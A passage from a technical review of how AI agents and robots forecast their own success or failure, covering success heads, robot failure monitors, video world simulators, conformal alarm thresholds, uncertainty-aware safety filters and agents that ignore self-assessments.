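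The experiment gives good evidence that an agent with a success head can adapt to new manipulation tasks better than DreamerV3, and some evidence that the head ranks successes above failures during that adaptation. It does not show whether the head would have forecast a low chance of success before the first attempt. Nor do accuracy and AUROC test whether a forecast of 80% means success in 80% of cases. To test both, researchers could freeze the head before the novel tasks, record one forecast at the start of each episode and compare these forecasts with the success rate on each task.

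### The language-model version

Valiente and Pilly tested the second version of MUSE on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and objects and types commands to complete chores. On novel tasks, the agent's success forecasts had an AUROC of 0.66 before adaptation and 0.93 afterwards. Its success rate rose from 84% to 90%.

An AUROC of 0.66 is better than chance but too low to give reliable warnings of failure. The agent began with a high success rate on the novel tasks but had limited ability to predict which attempts would fail. Its self-assessment improved mainly as it received feedback from those tasks. If the DreamerV3 version behaves the same way, its score for the first few adaptation episodes would be much lower than its 0.95 across all of them.

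Forecasts from individual steps raise another problem in a setting like this, because successful episodes tend to end early. Suppose successes take 15 steps and failures run until a limit of 50. Every step after the fifteenth then belongs to a failure. With equal numbers of successful and failed episodes, a forecaster that uses only the step count, and lowers its forecast as the count rises, has an AUROC of 0.85 over all steps, even though its forecasts in the first 15 steps don't distinguish successes from failures.

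*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measured this effect with other language-model agents. On ALFWorld, a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's text predicted success with an AUROC of 0.769. The untrained model's own confidence scored 0.517, close to chance. On TextWorld and WebShop, the formula scored 0.849 and 0.858. When the study scored whole tasks instead of steps, none of its training variants clearly changed the AUROC.

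The 0.769 is not directly comparable with MUSE's 0.66 or 0.93 because the agents and episodes differ, but it does set a minimum for future tests. A success head that works from individual steps should at least beat a formula that only counts them, on the same episodes, to show that it recognises its own competence.

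## Predicting failures in robot manipulation

The success head in MUSE uses the same latent state as the policy it evaluates. Most robots that handle objects have no comparable component. Their policies usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, so they have no reward head or critic, and often no world model. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. To predict failures, researchers add a monitor, a separate network that tracks the robot's behavior and signals when a failure is likely.

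### What the monitor shares with the policy

A robot can monitor itself with a separate network, just as a Dreamer agent's critic is separate from its actor, as long as the forecast is about the policy the robot is currently using and the robot gets it in time to react. Monitors differ in what they share with the policy, and this affects which failures they miss.

Some monitors read the policy's internal states. SAFE, a detector from 2025, trains a small network on a VLA's internal activations, which may show signs of trouble before the arm moves. But if the policy mistakes a glass door for an opening, its activations probably contain the same mistake.

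A monitor can also share the policy's world model. World action models first predict images of how a task should proceed, then compute the actions that would produce them. The monitor can keep the predicted images and compare them with the camera images.

An outside monitor receives only observations and actions, so it works without access to the policy's internals. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes one that tracks relationships between task-relevant objects. On three real tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so random guessing would average 50%.

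### Checking the policy's own prediction

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents FAVOR, a method that shares the policy's world model. Every few steps, a verifier compares the camera images with the image the policy predicted for that moment, taking into account the actions carried out. The verifier learned from successful and failed episodes, so it can ignore harmless differences such as blurred textures.

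On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.992. With a threshold set to raise an alarm in 5% of successful episodes, it detected 97.1% of failures. A plain pixel comparison detected 67.6%, and the best other method detected 73.5%. All the reported detection rates are consistent with a test set containing 34 failures, of which the verifier would have caught 33 and the best other method 25.

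Even this verifier would raise mostly false alarms, because the policy fails in only 2.15% of episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it would correctly flag about 21 failures and wrongly flag about 49 successes.

A match between prediction and observation also doesn't guarantee success. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found that consistency between predicted futures and actions was strongly associated with success, but failed attempts with little motion could look deceptively consistent. For example, a model can correctly predict that a stalled arm will stay still, even though the arm hasn't completed its task.

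Checking a robot's predictions against what it later observes can take very little compute. In *JEPA Policy* (2026), the policy predicts features of a future image along with its actions, so comparing the predicted features with the real ones takes one pass through the image encoder. The paper proposes the mismatch as a risk signal that needs calibration for each task, and leaves a comparison with dedicated monitors to future work.

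### How Foresight scores a rollout

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that gives an outside monitor its own world model.

1. The policy proposes its next action chunk $A_t$.
2. An image encoder turns a window of eight camera frames, $c_t$, into features. The encoder comes from V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding predictive architecture trained on internet video, and its weights stay fixed.
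3. A predictor, trained on recorded rollouts from the same benchmark or robot, computes the features that should follow from the proposed actions. Averaging over all parts of the image leaves 1,408 numbers:

$$z_t=\mathrm{Pool}\big(g(f(c_t),A_t)\big)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the predictor.

4. A small transformer reads all the predictions so far, along with their step numbers, and outputs a failure score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
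5. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $\delta_t$, which varies over time.

The transformer learns only from whether each rollout succeeded in the end. Every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure in training, including the steps before anything went wrong.

Foresight learns which sequences of predictions tend to end in failure. It doesn't measure surprise, since it doesn't compute the difference between predicted and observed features. The history matters because the same image can be normal at one point in a task and a sign of failure at another. A cup on the table is normal before a grasp, but if the cup is still there after the robot has tried to lift it, the grasp failed.

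This approach needs a predictor that responds correctly to actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) kept the starting state and the observed future fixed and changed only the action given to a latent world model. The prediction error could be lower with the wrong action than with the action that had produced the observed future. A monitor built on such a model could miss a mismatch between what the robot did and what happened.

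### Setting the alarm threshold

Foresight sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to limit how often a particular error occurs. Here the error is an alarm during a rollout that would have succeeded. The method needs only successful rollouts.

Let $\mu_t$ be the average score of successful rollouts at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ their spread. For each calibration rollout $i$, the method records the largest deviation above the average:

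$$R_i=\max_t\frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad \delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $\hat q$ is a high quantile of the values $R_i$. Suppose nine calibration rollouts have deviations of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6, and the robot may raise false alarms in at most 20% of successful rollouts. The deviation of a new successful rollout is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten deviations. It therefore has a 2 in 10 chance of exceeding the eighth-smallest calibration value, so $\hat q=1.8$.

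If the scores of successful rollouts average 0.20 at one step with a spread of 0.05, the threshold there is $0.20+1.8\times0.05=0.29$. At a later step, where the average is 0.35 and the spread is 0.10, the threshold is 0.53. A score of 0.40 therefore raises an alarm at the first step but not at the second. Because each $R_i$ is the largest deviation in a whole rollout, the 20% limit applies to the whole rollout rather than to each observation separately.

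The guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses, so even a detector that output random numbers would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that new successful rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts, and they may not after a change of kitchen or policy.

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 2% also requires at least 49 successful calibration rollouts. With fewer, even a threshold set at the highest deviation is too low. Foresight used a nominal 2% limit on one benchmark with only about 25 such rollouts, going by the paper's description of its data, which is enough for a limit of about 4%. Its formulas also estimate $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ from the same rollouts as the $R_i$, which weakens the guarantee further.

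### Foresight's results

Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight in three simulated settings. LIBERO-Long has ten multi-step tabletop tasks, ManiSkill-Long has tasks such as stacking six cubes, and BEHAVIOR-1K has household tasks for a mobile robot, such as cooking hot dogs in a microwave. They also tested it with four policies on two real robot arms, a ReactorX-200 and a Franka.

Their main alternatives were SAFE and two detectors trained only on successful rollouts, FAIL-Detect and random network distillation (RND). A fourth, used only in simulation, was Gauge, a monitor that reads a video world model. All but Gauge had access to the policy's internal states.

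The last column below gives the AUROC of a score based only on each task's success rate, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Setting | Typical steps | Foresight, AUROC | Best alternative | Task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 (SAFE) | 0.86 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 (RND) | 0.67 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 (SAFE) | 0.50 |
| ReactorX, ACT policy | 1,150 | 0.93 | 0.89 (SAFE) | 0.71 |
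| ReactorX, π0.5 policy | 1,190 | 0.87 | 0.78 (RND) | 0.54 |
| ReactorX, SmolVLA policy | 1,190 | 0.79 | 0.82 (RND) | 0.67 |
| Franka, GR00T N1.5 policy | 1,727 | 0.89 | 0.88 (FAIL-Detect) | 0.50 |

On LIBERO-Long, the policy succeeded in all 50 attempts at one task and in only one of 50 at another. A detector could score 0.86 there just by recognising the task, so the scores of 0.89 and 0.91 are less impressive than they look. BEHAVIOR-1K is more informative because every task had equal numbers of successes and failures. Foresight's score of 0.76 on that benchmark shows some ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones within a task.

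The transformer receives the step number, so episode length could also have helped it predict failures, as it helped the step-counting formula on ALFWorld. The ReactorX results largely avoid this problem because all episodes with a given policy lasted about equally long. They are probably the best evidence for the method, though each is based on only 120 episodes.

Foresight's balanced accuracy was 94% on LIBERO-Long, 80% on ManiSkill-Long and 78% on BEHAVIOR-1K, compared with 88%, 77% and 64% for the best alternatives. All of these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the false alarm limit that gave each method its best cross-validated score. The chosen limit for BEHAVIOR-1K was 20%.

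None of these scores measures how early the monitor raised the alarm. AUROC uses the highest failure score in the entire rollout. In the paper's examples, the robot drops a book or misses a hot dog, and the monitor detects the mistake and predicts that the task will fail as a result. This is different from recognising low competence before the robot first moves.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on which policy it was trained on. When trained on π0.5's rollouts, it predicted failures in ACT's with an AUROC of 0.94, but it scored only 0.56, close to chance, when trained on ACT's and tested on π0.5's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 can recover from mistakes. If π0.5 misses a toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then return for the lion, whereas ACT may fail after the same miss. So an outside monitor still forecasts the competence of a particular policy, even though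 it has no access to that policy's internals.

Foresight takes about 184 milliseconds per assessment on an H200, a data-centre processor. Nearly all of that time is spent running the world model, and the failure detector takes less than one millisecond. SAFE takes under 0.2 milliseconds because the policy has already computed the input SAFE uses. Foresight runs only once per action chunk, so with 16 movements per chunk and 20 movements a second, it would have 0.8 seconds for each assessment. A smaller processor on the robot might still be too slow.

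### Predicting failure without a world model

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that predicts failures by combining two signals from the policy. It uses neither a world model nor examples of failure.

The first signal is novelty. FIPER passes the policy's internal code for the current observation, $h(O_t)$, through a network $g$ with fixed random weights and a second network $f$ trained to imitate it on successful rollouts. The novelty score is the distance between their outputs:

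$$s(O_t)=\lVert f(h(O_t))-g(h(O_t))\rVert$$

The distance is small for familiar observations and tends to grow for unfamiliar ones, because $f$ has never learned what $g$ outputs there.

The other signal is uncertainty about what to do. Because the policy generates its actions at random, FIPER can sample many action chunks for the same observation and estimate their entropy. Entropy is high only when the chunks are scattered without clear alternatives. Variance would be misleading because it is also large when half the chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though each chunk is a clear plan.

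FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their conformal thresholds. Römer and colleagues require both because policies can often handle unfamiliar scenes, and actions can be briefly uncertain even in successful rollouts. They report that FIPER predicts failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. Sentinel, the monitor Agia describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), also works without failure data. It checks whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap, and uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress.

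FIPER's rule is weakest when a policy fails confidently in a familiar scene, like the robot that keeps driving at the concrete ramp, because both scores can stay low until the mistake produces unusual images. Foresight could recognise such a case earlier because it has learned from failures, but this kind of learning does not require a world model, since SAFE does it without one.

The fairest test of what the world model adds compares the versions of SAFE and Foresight that use LSTMs of the same size. SAFE's version had the higher AUROC on LIBERO-Long (0.91 against 0.86), ManiSkill-Long (0.82 against 0.76) and the Franka arm (0.79 against 0.66). Foresight's was higher on BEHAVIOR-1K (0.75 against 0.72) and with all three ReactorX policies. The world model makes monitoring possible without access to the policy and may help in some settings, but it doesn't consistently make the monitor more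 accurate.

### Running a policy inside a video model

A monitor like Foresight predicts the consequences of one action chunk and then receives new camera images. To forecast a whole task before starting, a robot would have to run its policy in a world model until the task ends.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to predict the images from four robot cameras, given the robot's planned positions. The policy acts on the generated images, and its actions determine the next ones. Each episode lasts eight seconds, and people judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot.

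The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. For one policy, the researchers also changed the scenes. The model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across only a handful of conditions. Yang's *WorldGym* similarly reports a high correlation between success rates in a video model and in reality.

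A high correlation doesn't mean these success rates can be used as forecasts, because correlation, like AUROC, would be just as high if every forecast were 30 points too low.

The error is also in the opposite direction from the one Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer-style agents, whose imagined rewards were too high. This may be because the robot policies hadn't trained inside the video model, so they couldn't have learned to exploit its errors. Faulty images could also make an attempt fail when it would have worked in reality. In one generated video, for example, a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

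### Failing for the wrong reasons

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies also fail in the same way in a generated world as in reality. For example, a robot might drop a cloth in reality but reach for the basket instead of the cloth in the generated video. Both attempts fail, but the robot needs a better grip to fix the first failure and a better choice of target to fix the second.

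The researchers ran each policy from the same starting conditions in a reference environment and in seven world models. Their main results come from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and cover 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 episodes for each combination. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error (such as a wrong target) or an execution error (such as a dropped object) and marked the stage at which it occurred.

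To find out how policies respond to small changes in a scene, the researchers also selected 60 pairs of similar conditions whose reference success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They measured how often each world model correctly predicted the direction of the change. As a baseline, they repeated the reference runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

| Measure | Best world model | Worst world model | Reference repeated |
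|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of failure stages across policies | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.90 |
| Average error in the frequency of failure types | 15.9 points | 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct direction after a change of position | 68.5% | 49.1% | 100% |
| Correct direction after a change of orientation | 59.0% | 25.6% | 95.0% |
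| Correct direction after a change of size | 75.8% | 28.8% | 100% |

DW05's success rates correlated with the reference better than any other model's, but its correlation for failure stages was only 0.05. In one task, a policy failed to grasp a small block in 66% of reference episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the generated videos would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

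Part of the error in the frequencies of failure types may simply come from a model producing too many failures overall, since each frequency is a share of all episodes. The correlations are also noisy, because each covers five policies, three of which are versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data.

These results are compatible with the more favourable ones for Veo, which wasn't among the seven models. Choromanski and colleagues compared success rates over all five tasks together, whereas WorldFailBench calculates correlations within each task and then averages them. Errors that cancel across tasks can improve only the first measure.

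### What a robot could foresee

To judge its competence, a robot needs a forecast for its current situation, and the world models were particularly bad at this. In 400 of 420 comparisons, they underestimated how much a change in the scene affected the success rate. In one task, a policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

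Monitoring a task as it runs is easier than forecasting its result because real images keep correcting the monitor's estimate of the scene. A monitor can detect a failed grasp, perhaps early enough for the robot to try again. But if the robot has dropped a glass, only a forecast made beforehand could have helped.

A robot could still use generated rollouts to compare policies across many situations, as the Veo results suggest. It could also correct a constant bias in its forecasts by comparing them with real results on a few tasks. But if its model predicts the same success rate for both positions of the bottle, the robot cannot distinguish them by adjusting that rate.

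## Acting on a self-assessment

An agent's judgement of its own competence is useful only if it changes a decision. For example, a robot that correctly expects to drop a glass but picks it up anyway still breaks the glass. The agent can go ahead with its policy, look for a better plan, gather data, switch to a safer policy or ask a person for help. The best choice depends on the forecast and on the value of success, failure and help.

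### The chance of success at which to proceed

Suppose success is worth 10, failure costs 30, and asking for help is worth 2 because a person can finish the task but doesn't like being interrupted. If the chance of success is $p$, proceeding is worth on average

$$10p-30(1-p)=40p-30$$

This exceeds 2 only if $p$ is above 0.8. More generally, if success is worth $G$, failure costs $C$ and help is worth $H$, the agent should proceed when

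$$p>\frac{C+H}{C+G}$$

If the penalty for failure were only 5, the threshold would fall to 7/15, or about 0.47. A robot that moves from a carpet to the top of a staircase therefore needs a higher threshold, even if its chance of success stays the same.

If the agent forecasts 0.85 when its true chance of success is 0.7, it expects to gain 4 and proceeds, but it gets −2 on average instead of the 2 it would have got by asking. Underconfidence can reduce the payoff even more. An agent that forecasts 0.7 when its true chance is 0.95 asks for help and gets 2, although proceeding would have gained 8 on average.

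A forecasting error does no harm if the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the 0.8 threshold. If the agent forecasts 0.99 and the true chance is 0.85, proceeding is still right. When they are on opposite sides, the loss is 40 times the distance between the true chance and 0.8, so it is small when the true chance is close to 0.8.

### What a test is worth

In the example, the agent decides whether to proceed or ask using only the average forecast. Epistemic uncertainty matters when the agent can also find out more before deciding.

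Suppose a robot at the foot of the wet metal ramp has two equally credible models. One predicts a 0.95 chance of success and the other 0.65. The average is 0.8, so proceeding and asking for help are both worth 2. If the robot could test the grip with one wheel and learn which model is right, it would proceed if the chance was 0.95, for a value of 8, and ask for help if it was 0.65, for a value of 2. The average is 5, compared with 2 without the test, so the test is worth up to 3. If both models predicted 0.8 because the outcome depended on a gust of wind, the test would be worth nothing.

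This calculation assumes that forecasts are right on average. In unfamiliar situations they are often too high, so an agent may also need a safety margin, like the bound on model error in the verify-then-promote rule. Agents also use forecasts to replan. MUSE chooses actions by their predicted success, and the delivery robot tested by Conlon and colleagues switched goals when a surprising observation triggered a new forecast. Replanning calls for the same caution, because the plan with the highest forecast is more likely than the others to have a forecast that is too high.

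### Self-monitoring modules that the agent ignored

Adding a self-assessment to an agent doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested this with a small agent in a simulated world shaped like a ring. The agent earned 1 for eating food and lost 5 when one of two predators caught it. Its network had three levels that processed information at different speeds, and Xie added three self-monitoring modules:

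- A metacognition module output a confidence value and measured surprise at changes in the network's own internal state.
- A self-model predicted that internal state five steps ahead.
- A "subjective duration" module adjusted how strongly the agent discounted later rewards.

In the first design, the agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it could learn to use or ignore. After 10,000 steps in the standard environment, agents with the modules ate 0.75 pieces of food per death, and agents without them ate 0.74. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs with different random seeds. The modules didn't provide a significant benefit with longer training or in harder environments either.

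The modules' outputs had become almost constant. In one run that Xie examined closely, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and it didn't change when the agent died. Changing the confidence value by 0.5 barely affected the agent's action probabilities. Xie points out that the modules computed their outputs from internal states that the policy could already use, so the agent had little to gain from using them.

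The second design built the modules into the agent's decisions. Low confidence increased exploration during training, surprise triggered an exchange of information between the three levels, and the policy received the self-model's predictions. Xie tested this design in a version of the world where predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, some food was poisonous and observations were noisy. The results after 50,000 steps were:

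| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger network | 1.18 |

The built-in design outscored the add-ons by 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium to large effect, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). This was the most favourable of three such comparisons. After 10,000 steps in the same environment, the built-in design had scored slightly lower than the add-ons, 0.84 against 0.87. Its advantage over having no modules was small and far from significant (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). Simply making the network larger gave the highest score, so the gain over the add-ons may not have come from self-monitoring.

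### What a null result in a small world can show

Twenty runs per agent are too few to rule out a useful benefit. The difference between 1.08 and 1.03 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to +0.26. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, Xie would have needed about 700 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The agent also had little opportunity to act on a self-assessment. It could only move left, move right or stay still. It couldn't decline a task, ask for help or hand control to a safer policy, so even a perfect forecast of its own death would have been useful only if it helped it choose a better move. After dying, the agent reappeared elsewhere and carried on.

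The modules also did not forecast the agent's results. Xie describes no training loss that would make the confidence value match how well the agent did. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that self-monitoring modules help automatically, and a warning that an agent can learn to ignore them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a calibrated outcome forecast would help in a task where failure has serious consequences and the agent has an alternative. A two-dimensional version of the world was even less informative, since its agents ate fewer than 0.06 pieces of food per death and had barely learned the task.

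### Falling back when the world model is unsure

A safety filter makes uncertainty a fixed part of choosing an action. It checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that look dangerous. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter, UNISafe, on the world model from DreamerV3.

The filter first needs a measure of danger. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if something has gone wrong, such as a block falling. The safety value is then, leaving out discounting,

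$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This is the worst margin the robot will encounter from now on if it does its best to avoid failure. If the margins along the best path are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the safety value is 0.2. If one of them is −0.1, the value is at most −0.1, however good the others are. A return works differently, because later rewards can make up for an earlier disaster.

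A fallback policy learns in imagination to keep the safety value as high as possible. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

A filter that relies on a world model's predictions works only as well as the model. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data contained no examples of entering a certain danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe spot, so a filter based on its predictions would have let the car drive in.

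UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble of small networks that predict the next latent state, and measures their disagreement $u$ after subtracting the noise that the networks themselves expect. It replaces the margin with

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement. Any step with more disagreement than this counts as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, which limits how often familiar behaviour triggers the filter.

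The measure uses the state and the action together because a wrongly imagined state can look ordinary. In a test with the car, a filter that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar separated safe from unsafe situations with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for one that used ensemble disagreement. This result fits the drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues observed.

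### How well the filter worked

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A DreamerV3 policy attempted this from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
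| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version measured disagreement by the variance between the networks' average predictions, without allowing for noise. It failed about as rarely as the standard version but left far more attempts unfinished, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty prevented many unnecessary interventions.

If we use the payoffs from the earlier example and score an unfinished attempt as 0, the robot would average −6.5 per attempt without the UNISafe filter and 1.2 with it. Asking for help every time would still be better, averaging 2. The filter makes a policy safer but doesn't determine whether the robot should attempt the task at all.

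A filter that ignores uncertainty can make a policy fail more often. With a second policy, trained by imitation, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe lowered it to 15%. However, UNISafe also left 28% of attempts unfinished, up from 4%. Seo and colleagues also tried penalizing uncertainty while training the policy, instead of filtering its actions. The resulting policy failed 63% of the time, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%.

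On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures. Because every sequence had ended in collapse, the test measures how well each filter prevents failures but not how often it disrupts good attempts.

The fallback policy is sometimes unreliable too, so Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for human help if even the fallback action leads to a step with too much disagreement. In their examples, the robot carried on when the target block had a new colour, which the model could still handle, and stopped when the whole scene looked very different. They give no error rates for this rule.

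The filter also accepts any prediction on which its networks agree, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong even in familiar regions.

### Giving the assessment to a person

A robot can also leave the decision to its operator. In Conlon and colleagues' crater experiment, each participant completed some tasks with the robot's reports and some without. For some participants the reports came from the robot's simulations, and for others the computer picked them at random.

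Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted the task, and 0.1 for each move they steered by hand. Aborting left them with 2 points, so letting the robot drive was better on average whenever its chance of success was above 0.4. Participants who steered 30 moves by hand lost as many points as those who aborted.

The paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22 for the drop in failures with genuine reports, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, which is a small effect. The test also treats 904 tasks as independent, although many came from the same people. Whether the robot drove well or chose half its actions at random affected the outcome more, with an effect size of 0.35. Aborted tasks also increased and the paper reports no average scores, so we don't know whether the participants' decisions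 earned them more points overall.

Participants steered the robot more when it reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence. They tended to do this even when the reports were random, so people can act on a robot's mistaken self-assessment instead of correcting it. Genuine reports did not significantly increase participants' stated trust in the robot.

In later work, Conlon and colleagues tested whether a robot could update its report while driving. They ran 20 simulated drives in each of three conditions and scored how well the robot's observations fitted its predictions, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.88 when the model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the patch was missing from the model, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. The second and third averages differ from the first by 18 and 20 standard deviations, which is possible because repeated drives in the same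 simulator hardly vary. The results show that the robot can detect a badly wrong model. The study didn't measure how well an operator would use the warning, because the part with a human operator was only a demonstration.

In the study, checking an observation took 0.003 seconds, while making a new forecast took 46 seconds on average, during a drive that was supposed to last at most 60 seconds. Each forecast used only ten simulations. If the true chance of success is 0.8, ten simulations give a standard error of 0.13, which is too large to distinguish 0.7 from 0.85.

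### A perfect simulator that agents seldom used

Language-model agents can also fail to use a good forecast. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that process both images and text, including versions of GPT-5 and Llama 4. In tasks such as navigating a room or pushing boxes to their goals, an agent could either act or first simulate an action in a world model. This world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

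Even so, most of the models did worse on average in these tasks with access to the simulator. Across all the experiments, which also included questions about images, some agents used the world model in fewer than 1% of cases. They misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance fell by up to 5%. Within the GPT family, larger models used the simulator less often than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem is deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and using it. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figures may be out of date.

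### Deciding which experiments to run

Designers can fix a rule for when to trust a prediction instead of leaving this choice to the agent. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write machine-learning programs, where testing one idea can mean training a whole model. Its world model, a language model with 4 billion parameters, reads a program and predicts what running it would print, including error messages and the final score. On programs it hadn't seen, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without special training.

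The world model also gives a confidence value, which is the probability it assigns to the most likely way for the program to end, such as a clean finish or a particular type of error. If confidence is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it continues as if the prediction were true. There are two exceptions. The agent always runs a program with the best predicted score so far, because the final submission needs a real result, and it skips any program that the model expects to exceed the time limit.

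The thresholds differ because the cost of checking differs. If a real run costs $K$ and acting on a wrong prediction costs $L$, the agent should trust a prediction with confidence $c$ when $(1-c)L<K$, that is, when

$$c>1-\frac{K}{L}$$

A program that fails usually crashes within seconds, so checking a predicted failure takes little time and the threshold for predicted failures should be high. A successful program may train for hours, so the threshold for predicted successes should be lower. Ko and colleagues chose their thresholds through trial runs rather than with this formula, but they followed the same pattern, using 0.50 for predicted successes and either 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on how the agent searched for programs.

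The rule was tested on 17 machine-learning competitions, with three runs of up to 12 hours for each of five search methods. The rule reduced the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40%. For one method that picks the best of several candidates, the time fell from 8.9 to 6.0 hours. The agents' average position on the competition leaderboards rose slightly for four methods and fell slightly for one, but most of these changes could be due to chance.

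Skipping runs at random would also save time, so Ko and colleagues compared the confidence rule with random skipping in a separate test. The confidence rule reached a similar leaderboard position with 19% less real execution. The confidence value therefore helped identify which predictions the agent could rely on.

The world model had learned from about 500,000 earlier runs on the same 17 competitions. On three competitions outside its training data, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Unless its confidence fell by a similar amount, the same thresholds would make the agent skip runs it needed.
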